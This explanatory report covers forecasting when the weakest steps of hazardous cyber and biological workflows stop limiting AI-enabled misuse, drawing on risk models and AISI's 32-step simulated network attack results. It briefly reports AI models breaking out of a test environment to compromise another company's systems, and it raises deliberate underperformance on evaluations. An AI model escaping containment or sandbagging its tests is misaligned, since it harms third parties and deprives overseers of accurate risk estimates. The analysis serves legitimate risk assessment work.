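# Forecasting when the weakest steps of hazardous workflows stop limiting AI risk

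## What has to be forecast, and why one overall skill level does not show it

A hazardous workflow, such as breaking into a network or making a weapon, is a sequence of steps that must all succeed to cause serious harm. AI systems can help with some of these steps, and people who assess the danger often give a system a single grade, such as novice, graduate or expert. Current systems' abilities vary too much across tasks for a single grade to be enough.

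Suppose a workflow has four steps that fail independently. A model succeeds at each of the first three 90% of the time, roughly as often as a human specialist, and at the fourth 5% of the time. Its average score is 69%, and an examiner would call it expert-level on three of the four steps. Yet someone who relies on the model for every step will finish the workflow in fewer than 4% of attempts, because the chances multiply. Calling the model "expert-level" badly overstates the danger in that person's case. The label understates the danger when the user has spent a career on the fourth step and knows nothing about the other three. If she never fails at her own step, the model raises her chance of finishing from almost zero to 73%. "Expert-level" suggests the help of one more expert, but she has gained a specialist for every step she lacked.

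The grade is also a poor guide to how much more a new version of the model would help a novice. Suppose the next version raises success on the fourth step from 5% to 50% and improves nothing else. The average rises from 69% to 80%, which looks like an ordinary upgrade, but the chance that a novice finishes the workflow with the model's help rises tenfold, to about 36%. Perfecting one of the other three steps instead would have added less than half a percentage point to that chance. The fourth step is the limiting step, the one whose improvement would most raise the chance of completing the whole workflow.

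A forecaster wants to know the closing date, by which no required step still keeps actors of a given tier, helped by AI, from completing the workflow at a stated success rate. An actor tier is a level of skill and resources among the people using the AI, such as novice, expert or expert team. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), pictures this as a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible, and the ladder is whatever the actor can use to get there, including money, staff, equipment and know-how. Most actors already have some of the rungs. AI supplies others, and a rung that one actor badly needs may be worthless to another who already has it.

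Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with the AI than with the tools available without it. In biology, the usual comparison is with a web search. Zhang and colleagues, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, asked whether language models let novices "perform better than with internet-only resources". A high exam score does not answer this, because an exam has no comparison group and usually covers only the steps that can be tested in writing.

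### Where the idea of jaggedness comes from

The term for this unevenness comes from research on office work. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave realistic assignments to 758 management consultants, some of whom had access to GPT-4, then the most capable model available. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. The researchers also chose one business problem that was beyond the model's abilities. It was solved by 84% of the consultants without AI, 71% of those with GPT-4, and 60% of those with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting. The AI-assisted answers still scored higher for coherence, so the model's good writing helped to hide its weakness at solving the problem.

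The working paper appeared in September 2023 and the journal version in March 2026, according to Harvard's D^3 institute in *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) repeats Gans's attribution of a related phrase, "jagged intelligence", to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

A system has a jagged profile when it is far stronger at some abilities than at others, in a pattern unlike a human's. This difference from humans makes forecasting harder. People's abilities are uneven too, but in familiar ways, so an employer who sees a candidate do three difficult things can guess fairly well whether she can do a fourth. The same guess about a model is much less reliable.

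Performance is also uneven within a single step. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes systems that do well on average but have pockets of high error, where a small change in wording or formatting can turn success into failure. A model that scores 90% on a step may therefore succeed nearly every time on nine versions of it and fail nearly every time on the tenth. Such a model would be of little help to an actor whose plan depends on the tenth version.

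### How researchers profile it

Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure how uneven a model's abilities are. For each task in a chosen list, they find the average human score μ and the standard deviation σ, a measure of how much human scores vary. A model that scores x gets z = (x − μ) / σ, the number of standard deviations it is above or below the human average. They cap z at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman result does not dominate the rest. The list of z-scores is the model's jaggedness profile, and the standard deviation of those scores is its jaggedness index, J = √[(1/N) Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²], where N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the mean z-score.

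Their worked example compares two Gemini models on competition mathematics and on visual puzzles:

| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual reasoning (z) | Mean | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The older model scored in about the top 3% of human competitors in mathematics and the bottom 16% of people in visual reasoning. One generation later, the visual reasoning score had risen by about 1.5 standard deviations and the mathematics score by 0.3. Two tasks are far too few to characterise a model, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only to illustrate the method, but the figures do show how quickly a weak skill can improve.

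The profile is more useful than the index for finding a closing date. The index measures spread, so a model scores zero whether it is equally bad or equally good at everything, and the index falls both when a weak skill improves and when a strong one gets worse. A forecaster needs to compare the model's score on the weakest step the workflow requires with the level that step demands, which may be well above or well below the human average.

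Morris and colleagues recommend watching both the spikes and the general floor of ability. Complex catastrophic acts draw on several skills together, so a rising floor may mean that a model is becoming able to carry out a whole plan. They also suggest that a very jagged system could pose less risk of escaping human control, because it still depends on people to do what it cannot. That seems plausible for a system acting alone, but it is little reassurance about misuse, where a person is willing to do those parts. Morris and colleagues present both ideas as hypotheses that still need empirical work.

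*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight cognitive abilities for several AI systems and found that the systems differed in overall level but had similar strengths and weaknesses. Memory for facts, language and social cognition ranked near the top, while action planning and instrumental reasoning ranked near the bottom. If this order is stable, forecasters at least know which abilities to watch, but a comparison between systems cannot show that the order will last.

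Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose ranking AI systems against a representative sample of adults on ten faculties. They expect a system that scores below the human median on even one faculty to struggle with at least some real-world tasks. They also say that these profiles cannot replace end-to-end tests, in which a system carries out the whole workflow. In the four-step example, the step "plan the operation" draws on memory, reasoning and attention together, so no single faculty score is enough to predict whether it will succeed.

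### Three abilities that have lagged

Three abilities have tended to hold AI back in hazardous workflows.

The first is autonomous execution, which means carrying out steps with real tools and without a person supplying the next move. It has lagged because training works best where a computer can check the answer, and a computer can rarely check the choice of what to do next in an open-ended project. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, included such open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

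OpenAI's figures for its own agents show that autonomy can vary widely between steps in building AI. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the agents succeeded without human intervention 79% of the time when they monitored training runs and 25% of the time when they wrote software for running finished models. The headline figure of 46% for two- to four-hour assignments does not show this difference. These are a company's estimates about its own product, and TechRadar adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction.

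Cyber operations are the main exception to the lag. CSIS finds that the threat has advanced faster there than in physical domains, because cyber operations take place entirely on computers and rely on skills that are easy to check.

Reliability over long tasks has lagged because small errors accumulate, and models appear to be worse than people at noticing and recovering from them. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes the human advantage to metacognition, the habit of monitoring one's own work. On this account, a person can complete a long task that a model fails, even if the model is better at every individual subtask.

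Hands-on work has lagged because it needs materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and struggle to write down. CSIS compares two results. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol as people with only the internet. In a separate trial, 153 participants did the laboratory work itself, and access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether they completed its several stages.

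That gap came partly from the models' advice, not only from the novices' lack of manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the trial's transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Their later comparison shows the advice becoming more accurate into 2026. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and warn biosecurity professionals against relying on laboratory inexperience as protection at all. Both pieces come from SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological misuse, which did the transcript analysis jointly with the research institute RAND.

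### The question, stated in full

A usable forecast specifies the date by which people will be able to complete the workflow, their actor tier, their success rate and their access to the model. If forecasters leave out any of these, they can disagree without noticing that they are answering different questions.

The date when a workflow's weakest step stops limiting risk can differ greatly between actors using the same model. CSIS takes nuclear weapons as its hardest case. No model gives an ordinary person the facilities or state authority that a weapons programme needs, so that person's date may lie beyond any useful forecast. A state with trained scientists and a civilian nuclear industry already has those things. It may instead lack specialised knowledge, which AI could plausibly supply.

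The success rate a forecaster requires can move the forecast date by more than a year. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's estimates as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, a factor of almost eleven. If horizons double every four months, the pace that Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart, the 80% horizon would take about fourteen months to reach 4 hours 49 minutes. This is a rough illustration, since it assumes that both horizons grow at the same pace. METR's tasks are also better defined and easier to check than most real work, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

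Which success rate matters depends on the consequences of failure. An actor with a 4% chance of success per attempt who can try fifty times unnoticed has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. An actor who gets only one attempt needs a far more reliable model to have the same chance.

Access covers which version of a system the actor can use, and with what safeguards and tools. Burnell and colleagues note that the ability people attribute to a model depends partly on the software around it, so a model with good tools may reach a closing date that the bare model would miss. A public product that refuses dangerous requests will reach it later than the same model without refusals, and a developer's internal version may reach it before any outsider has access. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations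 had broken out of their test environment and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. Even an accurate forecast of what the public could do with a released product would not have covered that event.

A forecaster can predict the date by choosing a year and estimating the probability, or by choosing a probability and estimating the year. "Even odds by 2029" and "one chance in ten by 2027" may express the same belief, but someone who has to build defences should probably plan for the earlier date.

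AI developers need to forecast the closing date, when a workflow's weakest steps stop limiting risk, because their safety frameworks tie precautions to it. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. A designation is a formal statement that a model has reached a threshold, or is being treated as if it has. Whether a designation comes early enough depends on the warning time, which is the interval between a signal that the closing date is near and the date itself.

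Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers who coined "jagged frontier", expects that interval to be short. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, he argues that "a system is only as functional as its worst components", that laboratories concentrate on whatever is holding a system back, and that fixing it makes all the abilities it was blocking usable at once. His main example is image generation, which improved suddenly and made AI-produced slide decks practical. OpenAI's agents have improved more gradually. TechRadar reports that their success rate on four- to eight-hour research assignments rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. If a weak step improves at that pace and somebody measures it separately, a forecaster gets several readings before it stops being a limit.

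## Breaking a workflow into steps and finding the limiting one

Measuring a weak step separately requires knowing which step it is. The arithmetic for finding it is simple, but it is harder to decide what counts as a step and whether success at one step makes success at the next more likely.

### The procedure

A forecaster first defines the scenario by specifying the actor tier, the target, the AI system used, and what counts as success. She then lists the steps the actor must complete and estimates, for each step i, the probability pᵢ that the actor succeeds given success at all earlier steps. The probability of completing the workflow is the product P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

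Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use this formula for both cyber and biological misuse in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They point out that it is the chain rule of probability, so it is exact even when the steps are related, as long as each p assumes success at every earlier step.

Finally, she asks how much removing each obstacle would raise the chance of completing the workflow. Suppose she estimates the four steps' chances of success at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.05, which multiply to 2.5%. Perfecting the first three steps only doubles the overall chance, to 5%. Raising the last step to 0.5 instead multiplies it by ten, to 25%. The table gives the chance of completing the whole workflow after perfecting one step at a time, for three values of the fourth step.

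| Change | Fourth step at 0.05 | Fourth step at 0.5 | Fourth step at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 25.2% | 47.9% |
| Perfect the first step | 2.8% | 28.0% | 53.2% |
| Perfect the second step | 3.2% | 31.5% | 59.9% |
| Perfect the third step | 3.6% | 36.0% | 68.4% |
| Perfect the fourth step | 50.4% | 50.4% | 50.4% |

Perfecting a step divides P by that step's probability, so in a simple chain the limiting step is the one with the lowest p. The fourth step is limiting until it passes 0.7, and then the third step takes over. At the start, perfecting one step could multiply the risk by twenty. By the last column, perfecting any single step can multiply it by no more than about 1.4, and larger increases require improving several steps. A forecaster who keeps tracking the fourth step as it rises from 0.95 towards 1 will learn almost nothing about the risk.

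Imagining each step made perfect is a convenient test, but it treats all steps as equally easy to improve. Suppose that over the next year the third step is likely to go from 0.7 to 0.9 and the fourth only from 0.05 to 0.06. The third step would then raise the total more that year (by a factor of 1.29, against 1.2 for the fourth), although the fourth would still be what keeps the total low. Both tests are worth using, because the first shows where the barrier is and comparing likely improvements shows where the next change will probably come from.

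### Steps with more than one route

Some steps can succeed in several ways. For example, an intruder may get into a network by deceiving an employee or exploiting a software flaw. Such a step fails only if every route fails, so if the routes succeed or fail independently, its probability of success is 1 − Π(1 − p), where p is each route's probability of success and Π means multiplying across the routes.

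Suppose the fourth step in the example has three routes, each with a 5% chance. The step then succeeds 14% of the time and the workflow 7% of the time, nearly three times the original figure. A forecaster who studied only one route would badly understate the risk, even with a correct estimate for that route. Anterola and colleagues criticize simple models of biological attacks for this reason. They argue that obtaining materials and delivering the weapon each allow several routes, so a model that gives either stage one small probability yields a lower bound on the risk.

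New routes are also easy to miss when tracking progress. If AI opens a second route with a 40% chance of success but doesn't improve the old one, the step's overall chance of success rises from 5% to 43%, while tests of the old route show no change.

The same formula applies to repeated tries at a single step. Twenty independent tries at 5% each give a 64% chance of at least one success, which would raise the whole workflow's chance of success from 2.5% to 32%. So a step that an actor can retry easily and without being noticed is a much weaker barrier than its success rate per try suggests.

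Both results, however, assume that the routes or attempts succeed or fail independently. If all three routes need the same missing skill, having three is little better than having one. A model that fails for the same reason each time will not succeed on the twentieth try. Sometimes trying one route rules out the others, for instance because a failed attempt alerts the defender. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "CHOICE" gate, and the actor's chance of success is then only that of the route he picks.

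The number of usable routes through a step is often disputed. Anterola and colleagues describe it as an unresolved expert judgement for their two biological stages, and think the number may vary with the actor tier. That seems right, since a well-equipped team may have several options where a novice has one.

### Why the limiting step depends on the actor

As a reasonable first approximation, an actor with skills of his own does each step himself or relies on the model, whichever is better at it.

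A specialist who succeeds at the fourth step 90% of the time has a 45% chance of finishing with the model's help on the other three, and her limiting step is the third. Raising the model's success rate on the fourth step to 0.5, which helps a novice so much, doesn't improve her chances. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 on the third step increases her chance of finishing from 45% to 58%, but the novice's only from 2.5% to 3.2%. Two forecasters could therefore disagree about which upgrade was the dangerous one and both be right, if one had the novice in mind and the other the specialist.

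The approximation can fail in either direction. In the consulting experiment described earlier, people with GPT-4 did worse on the problem that was beyond it, so actors don't always know when to ignore the model. An actor may also buy what he lacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes criminals who carry out only part of an attack and sell the result, which leaves their customers limited by the steps that nobody sells.

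### Modelling a real workflow

Both papers by Murray's team come from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. The methodology paper extends the basic procedure to six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining an actor, a target and a type of attack. Their cyber categories allow 560 combinations, which they cut down using historical records and plausibility.
2. Split each scenario into the number of actors, the attempts each one makes per year, the probability of success at each step, and the harm from a success.
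3. Estimate all of these for a world without AI, to have something to compare against.
4. Pick a measurable indicator of AI ability for each quantity, usually a benchmark.
5. Ask experts what each quantity would become if the AI could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a certain difficulty and no further.
6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges many thousands of times and combine them, which gives a spread of possible results and not a single number.

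The fifth step is the most useful for forecasting. The experts answer for about five levels of difficulty, including levels that no model has reached yet. This links test scores to step probabilities in advance, so when a new model comes out, the forecaster can look up the probabilities that match its score.

The modeller must judge how finely to split the workflow. Murray and colleagues note that narrow steps are easier to estimate and easier to match to a benchmark. But each split requires the modeller to specify particular ways of succeeding, and she will miss some that an expert would have allowed for when judging the step as a whole. Experts may also picture different methods for the same narrow step, in which case their combined estimates don't correspond to any coherent attack. The team's rule is to keep splitting until an expert can estimate each step, but to stop earlier if good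 data already exist on how often the larger step succeeds.

In the companion report on cyber risk, Murray and colleagues apply the method to nine scenarios, from amateur fraud to espionage by states. In one, criminal groups extort small companies by stealing their data and locking them out of it. They estimate that without AI, the chance of completing the technical part is 6.4%. They get this figure by multiplying the chances of success at a series of steps, most of which look fairly easy. For example, they put moving between machines inside the network at 65%, collecting the data at 90%, keeping control of the intruding software at 90%, and the final disruption at 80%. These four multiply to 42%, so the remaining steps must together come to about 15%.

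The team did not ask experts to re-estimate any step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. This is sensible, because perfecting such a step could raise the total by at most 18%.

The scenario also shows why the forecaster has to define success at the start. The 6.4% doesn't include the chance that the victim pays, which the team puts at about 30% and counts as part of the size of the harm. If success means getting the money, the victim's decision becomes a step. In the estimates for attackers using the best AI of late 2025, the most likely value for payment is 34%, well below the lowest technical step at 61%. Payment would then be the limiting step, and no benchmark of hacking ability measures it.

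Those estimates also include a case where the harder of two steps changes as AI improves. With late-2025 AI, breaking in has a most likely value of 66% and moving between machines 70%. For a model that could solve everything in the two benchmarks the team used, breaking in rises to 77% while moving between machines barely changes, at 71%, so moving between machines becomes the harder step. Such a model is no longer entirely hypothetical. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected one of the benchmarks, Cybench, as an indicator because models were solving about 93% of it.

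Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine scenarios, the extortion of small companies. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, the team asked a language model to answer as five different security experts. The team also ran these simulated experts on the extortion scenario for comparison, and the figures in the last two paragraphs for attackers using AI come from that run.

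### Probability, cost and rate of attack

Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) looks for bottlenecks in the stages of an attack that used to demand a lot of time, money or expertise. It argues that the main danger is a collapse in those demands. It proposes tracking the time, money and expertise needed for a basket of typical attacks, updated as attackers' methods change, and compares this to measuring inflation with a basket of goods.

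To choose attacks for the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 recorded cases of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks and settled on seven representative types. They then looked for the stages of each that took the most resources, using detailed timelines of past breaches and experts' estimates of the relative resources each stage took in historical cases. According to Murray and colleagues, a stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources. The last step is to test how much a model reduces the resources needed for those stages, using measures such as time taken, success rate and the skill the user still needs.

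The DeepMind team tried this on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges, including only one of the twelve hardest. They concluded that the AI of the time mainly made attackers faster and let them work at larger scale. That model is now several generations old, so its score is a poor guide to current systems. The team also found that evaluators concentrated on testing whether AI could exploit software flaws and neglected earlier and later stages, such as gathering information and avoiding detection, where AI also showed promise. This finding has probably aged better than the score, and it matters because forecasters cannot tell when a step stops being the limiting one if nobody tests it.

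Cost and probability of success can point to different limiting steps. Suppose the four steps in the example cost 15, 15, 65 and 5 units, and the actor stops at the first failure. The 10% rule selects the first three steps but misses the fourth, which costs little but fails 95% of the time. An average attempt costs about 78 units, and since only 2.5% of attempts succeed, each success costs about 3,090. Doubling the fourth step's probability of success to 10% halves that cost. An AI that cuts the cost of the third step by 90% has roughly the same effect, reducing the cost per success to about 1,420 without changing the probability of success. Either measure alone would miss one of these changes.

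In practice the gap may be smaller, because a step that usually fails will have a high estimated cost if analysts count all the failed tries. Murray and colleagues still prefer probability, mainly because a cost estimate has to convert time, money and knowledge into a common unit. They grant that cost may give a simpler notion of uplift.

Total harm depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate. In the extortion scenario, Murray and colleagues assume ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year. At a 6.4% success rate, 128 of those attacks succeed, causing roughly $0.8 million in damage each and $102 million in total. Doubling the number of attempts would increase the damage as much as doubling the success rate, without making any step easier.

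Across the nine scenarios, no single factor consistently drove the increase in harm. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor, which the simulated experts attributed to the risk of arrest and a shortage of infrastructure. But Anterola and colleagues note that if AI systems ran attacks on their own at machine speed, the number of attempts might depend on the AI's abilities instead of the number of criminals.

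The right measure depends on the actor. For someone who gets one chance at a catastrophic attack, the probability of success matters most, and it also defines the closing date. For criminals who can keep trying, the cost of a success is a better guide because it determines how many failures they can afford. A government worried about the total damage from common crime also needs the rate. A reassuring answer for one kind of actor does not necessarily hold for another.

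### When two methods point to different steps

Anterola and colleagues encountered a mismatch while building their cyber model, which took its probabilities for each phase from the extortion scenario. They report that the expert estimates behind that scenario placed AI's largest gains in breaking in and running the intruders' software. But when Folkerts and colleagues tested AI agents on a 32-step attack in a cyber range, a simulated corporate network, the agents' bottlenecks were moving between machines and getting data out.

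The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. The experts estimated how much AI would improve a human criminal group's chances at each step, and the size of that improvement doesn't show which step is hardest. For example, the group already had a 65% chance of moving between machines without AI, so AI could multiply that chance by about 1.5 at most. On the range, the agents had to do everything without human help, and they got stuck where agents are weak. The range also gave every agent the same way in, to keep the results comparable, so it could not measure how much AI helps with finding one. The criminal group's goal was extortion, while the agents' goal was control of the whole network.

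The two sets of findings may also be more similar than Anterola and colleagues' comparison implies. In their detailed results, Murray and colleagues list moving between machines as one of the five phases where AI has the most influence. They add that the pattern varies by scenario.

Anterola and colleagues tested how much the mismatch mattered by varying the two phases that had stopped the agents and holding everything else fixed. The chance of completing the attack ranged from about 5% to 12%, around a central value of 8.4%. They treat the central value as a placeholder, and their headline estimates of harm use results from the range instead.

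A forecaster can use both kinds of evidence if she matches each to the right actor. The range better shows what a novice could do by handing the job to an agent, while the expert estimates are closer to what a competent group could do with AI as an assistant. If she took the probabilities from one and the limiting step from the other without checking that they describe the same attack, her model would fit neither actor.

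### Correlated steps

Success at one step is often evidence of success at the next, because the same skill helps with both. Ignoring this can badly distort the forecast, and the chain rule alone does not fix it.

A workflow might have two hard steps. One in ten actors is skilled and succeeds at each step 90% of the time. The rest are unskilled and succeed at each step 5% of the time. Across all actors, each step has a success rate of 13.5%. Multiplying the two rates gives a 1.8% chance of completing both steps, but the true figure is 8.3%, because the skilled actors tend to pass both.

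A forecaster can avoid this error by estimating the second step's success rate only among actors who complete the first. Most of them are skilled, so that rate is 62%, and multiplying it by the first step's success rate gives the correct 8.3%. But the 62% rate would not hold if AI made the first step trivial, because that step would no longer filter out unskilled actors. Many of them would reach the second step and most would fail there, so only 13.5% of all actors would finish, not 62%.

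The remedy is to model each actor tier separately. When the first step becomes trivial, skilled actors' chance of success rises from 81% to 90% and unskilled actors' from 0.25% to 5%, and each forecast is right for its tier. Anterola and colleagues recommend conditioning on the actor tier in their biological model because a team that has managed one laboratory stage is more likely to manage the next. They admit that their cyber model does not condition on tier.

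A Bayesian network is a more general way to represent such links. It consists of a diagram of events, with arrows from causes to effects, and a table of probabilities for each event given its causes. In the example, "skill" would have an arrow to each of the two steps. The network also updates its probabilities as evidence comes in. If a team passes the first step, the probability that it is skilled rises from 10% to 67%.

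Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using these networks to decide when AI-related cyber risk becomes intolerable. They object that many existing thresholds rest on benchmark scores alone or on narrow scenarios. A network could combine benchmarks with other evidence, show the uncertainty, and change as new information arrives. They illustrate the idea with AI-written scam messages, breaking the general worry into measurable variables.

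The probabilities in a network still have to be estimated, and each extra link between steps requires more of them. Murray and colleagues build their cyber models as Bayesian networks, but they keep the work manageable by linking each step only to the one before it and to a benchmark score. They warn that these models cannot generally be used to calculate how success at one step affects the chances of success at another. The models can give the overall probability of success, but they are less suited to predicting what happens when AI removes one obstacle and a different group of attackers reaches the next.

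The quality of the testing may also affect many steps at once. If evaluators fail to draw out an AI model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperforms, every step whose difficulty is estimated from those tests will look harder than it is. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other uncertainty in a risk model that included it.

### Missing steps and double counting

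Leaving out a required step makes the workflow look easier than it is, while leaving out a route makes it look harder. Modellers can allow for missing routes with a "leak" term, a small probability of success by some means they haven't thought of. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their list of routes is incomplete but set this term to zero for simplicity, which probably biases their estimates downward.

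A model can also include too much. Treating a helpful but optional step as required lowers the product without justification, and so does counting the same failure twice. The extortion model, for instance, accounts for the quality of the victim's backups when estimating movement between machines, so the team took care not to subtract for it again at the final stage.

Splitting a step can also lower the estimate by accident. Suppose an expert would give a whole step a 70% chance of success. If she splits it into five equally likely parts, each should get about 93%. If she cautiously gives each part 80% instead, her estimate for the step falls to 33%. A forecaster who gets a surprisingly low total from a long chain should estimate a few larger chunks directly and check whether the results agree.

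Even a well-built list of steps can hide where AI is helping. In some of the cyber scenarios, Murray and colleagues set the chance of success for preparatory steps at 100%, on the reasoning that an attacker who fails to prepare never starts. Better preparation then shows up as a higher chance of success at a later step, such as breaking in. A reader of the table would conclude that AI makes no difference to preparation, when AI's help with preparation may be what raised the later figure.

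### Invented precision

A product of many guesses looks more exact than it is. For the four steps of the extortion model listed above, the team's plausible ranges are 50–80%, 75–95%, 80–100% and 60–90%. Multiplying the lowest values gives 18%, and multiplying the highest gives 68%. The estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction unless the team misjudged something that affects all four steps, such as the strength of the defences.

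The estimates for attackers using AI are even less certain. Human and simulated experts both assessed only one scenario, and their probabilities for it agreed fairly well, differing by 6% on average. They disagreed far more about quantities such as the number of attackers, and some human estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times higher than the simulated ones. There is some evidence that expert review catches gross errors. The team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it gave to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. But this test involved only one reviewer, and a planted error is easier to spot than the difference between a probability of 60% and one of 75%.

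The problem is worse in biology. Anterola and colleagues point out that sophisticated modern attacks have a base rate of effectively zero, so nobody can test a model's predictions against outcomes. They therefore decline to set a biological threshold and only describe the evidence one would need, which does not yet exist. That evidence would have to show that AI raises success at the stages that currently hold actors back, since further gains at stages where AI models already excel would barely change the total.

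Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help set priorities. Even that may be optimistic for choosing between steps. With late-2025 AI, the simulated experts' ranges are 18% to 93% for breaking in, 10% to 92% for running the intruders' software, and 45% to 86% for moving between machines, so any of the three could be the limiting step.

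The forecaster can convey her uncertainty better by giving each candidate step a probability of being the limiting one. To estimate these probabilities, she can draw a value for every step from its range, note which step is lowest, and repeat this a few thousand times. If one step is lowest in 90% of the draws, she can concentrate on tracking that one. If three steps are each lowest in about a third of the draws, she needs to track all three, and the most valuable next experiment is probably the one that would show which of them is limiting.

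## Tracking autonomous execution in simulated cyberattacks

Autonomous execution has the best public record of catching up among the three lagging abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested a series of AI models on the same 32-step simulated attack on a company network. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o completed fewer than two steps on average. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete all 32.

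### The 32-step range

The simulation, which AISI calls The Last Ones, is the cyber range on which Folkerts and colleagues found agents getting stuck when they had to move between machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a network of about 20 machines in four sections. Experts planted weaknesses in it and arranged them in a chain of 32 steps. The agent starts out connected to the network and has to gain control of all of it. A model's score is the average number of steps it completes per run. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the chain, or under 40 minutes per step on average.

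Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. A run of that length with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 costs roughly $85. Nobody defends the network, it lacks the defensive software a well-protected company would have, and the agent faces no penalty for setting off alerts. The range therefore measures whether an agent can keep finding and carrying out the next step of an attack when it faces no opposition.

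The scores below come from Anterola and colleagues, who collected them from several sources, and from AISI's own reports.

| Model | Released | Average steps | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 (5 at full budget) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 (5 at full budget) |
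| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 or 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |

Sources give different success counts for GPT-5.5. Anterola and colleagues report 2 of 10, citing the safety document that OpenAI published with the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports 3 of 10. The counts may come from different batches of runs. The difference hardly matters for forecasting, because ten runs give such a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 56% for two successes and about 7% to 65% for three.

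The two published completion counts for Mythos Preview come from different versions of the model. The 3 of 10 in the table comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI then received a newer checkpoint (saved state) of the model, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues pair this later count with the first version's average of 22 steps. A forecaster who relied on that pairing would overestimate how often a model that averages 22 steps finishes the attack.

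The increase from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally capable versions would show a gap at least that large in the same direction nearly one time in five. But the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a second range that the first version had never solved, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Anthropic's partners received the newer version too. A forecaster who updates only when a company announces a new model would have missed this change.

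### Why complete attacks appear suddenly

The highest average number of steps completed rose fairly steadily, from 11 to 16 to 22, while the share of runs that completed the attack stayed at zero and then jumped to 30% and 60%. Multiplying probabilities explains most of this difference. Suppose a model succeeds at each of the 32 steps independently with probability p, and a run ends at its first failure. The model then completes the attack with probability p³² and completes p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p) steps on average.

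| Success per step | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 1.7 | under one in a million |
| 91% | 9.6 | 5% |
| 95.3% | 16 | 21% |
| 97.6% | 22 | 46% |
| 98.4% | 25 | 60% |

Raising the success rate per step from 91% to 98.4% makes complete attacks twelve times as common. The improvement is easier to see in the failure rate, which falls from 9% of steps to 1.6%.

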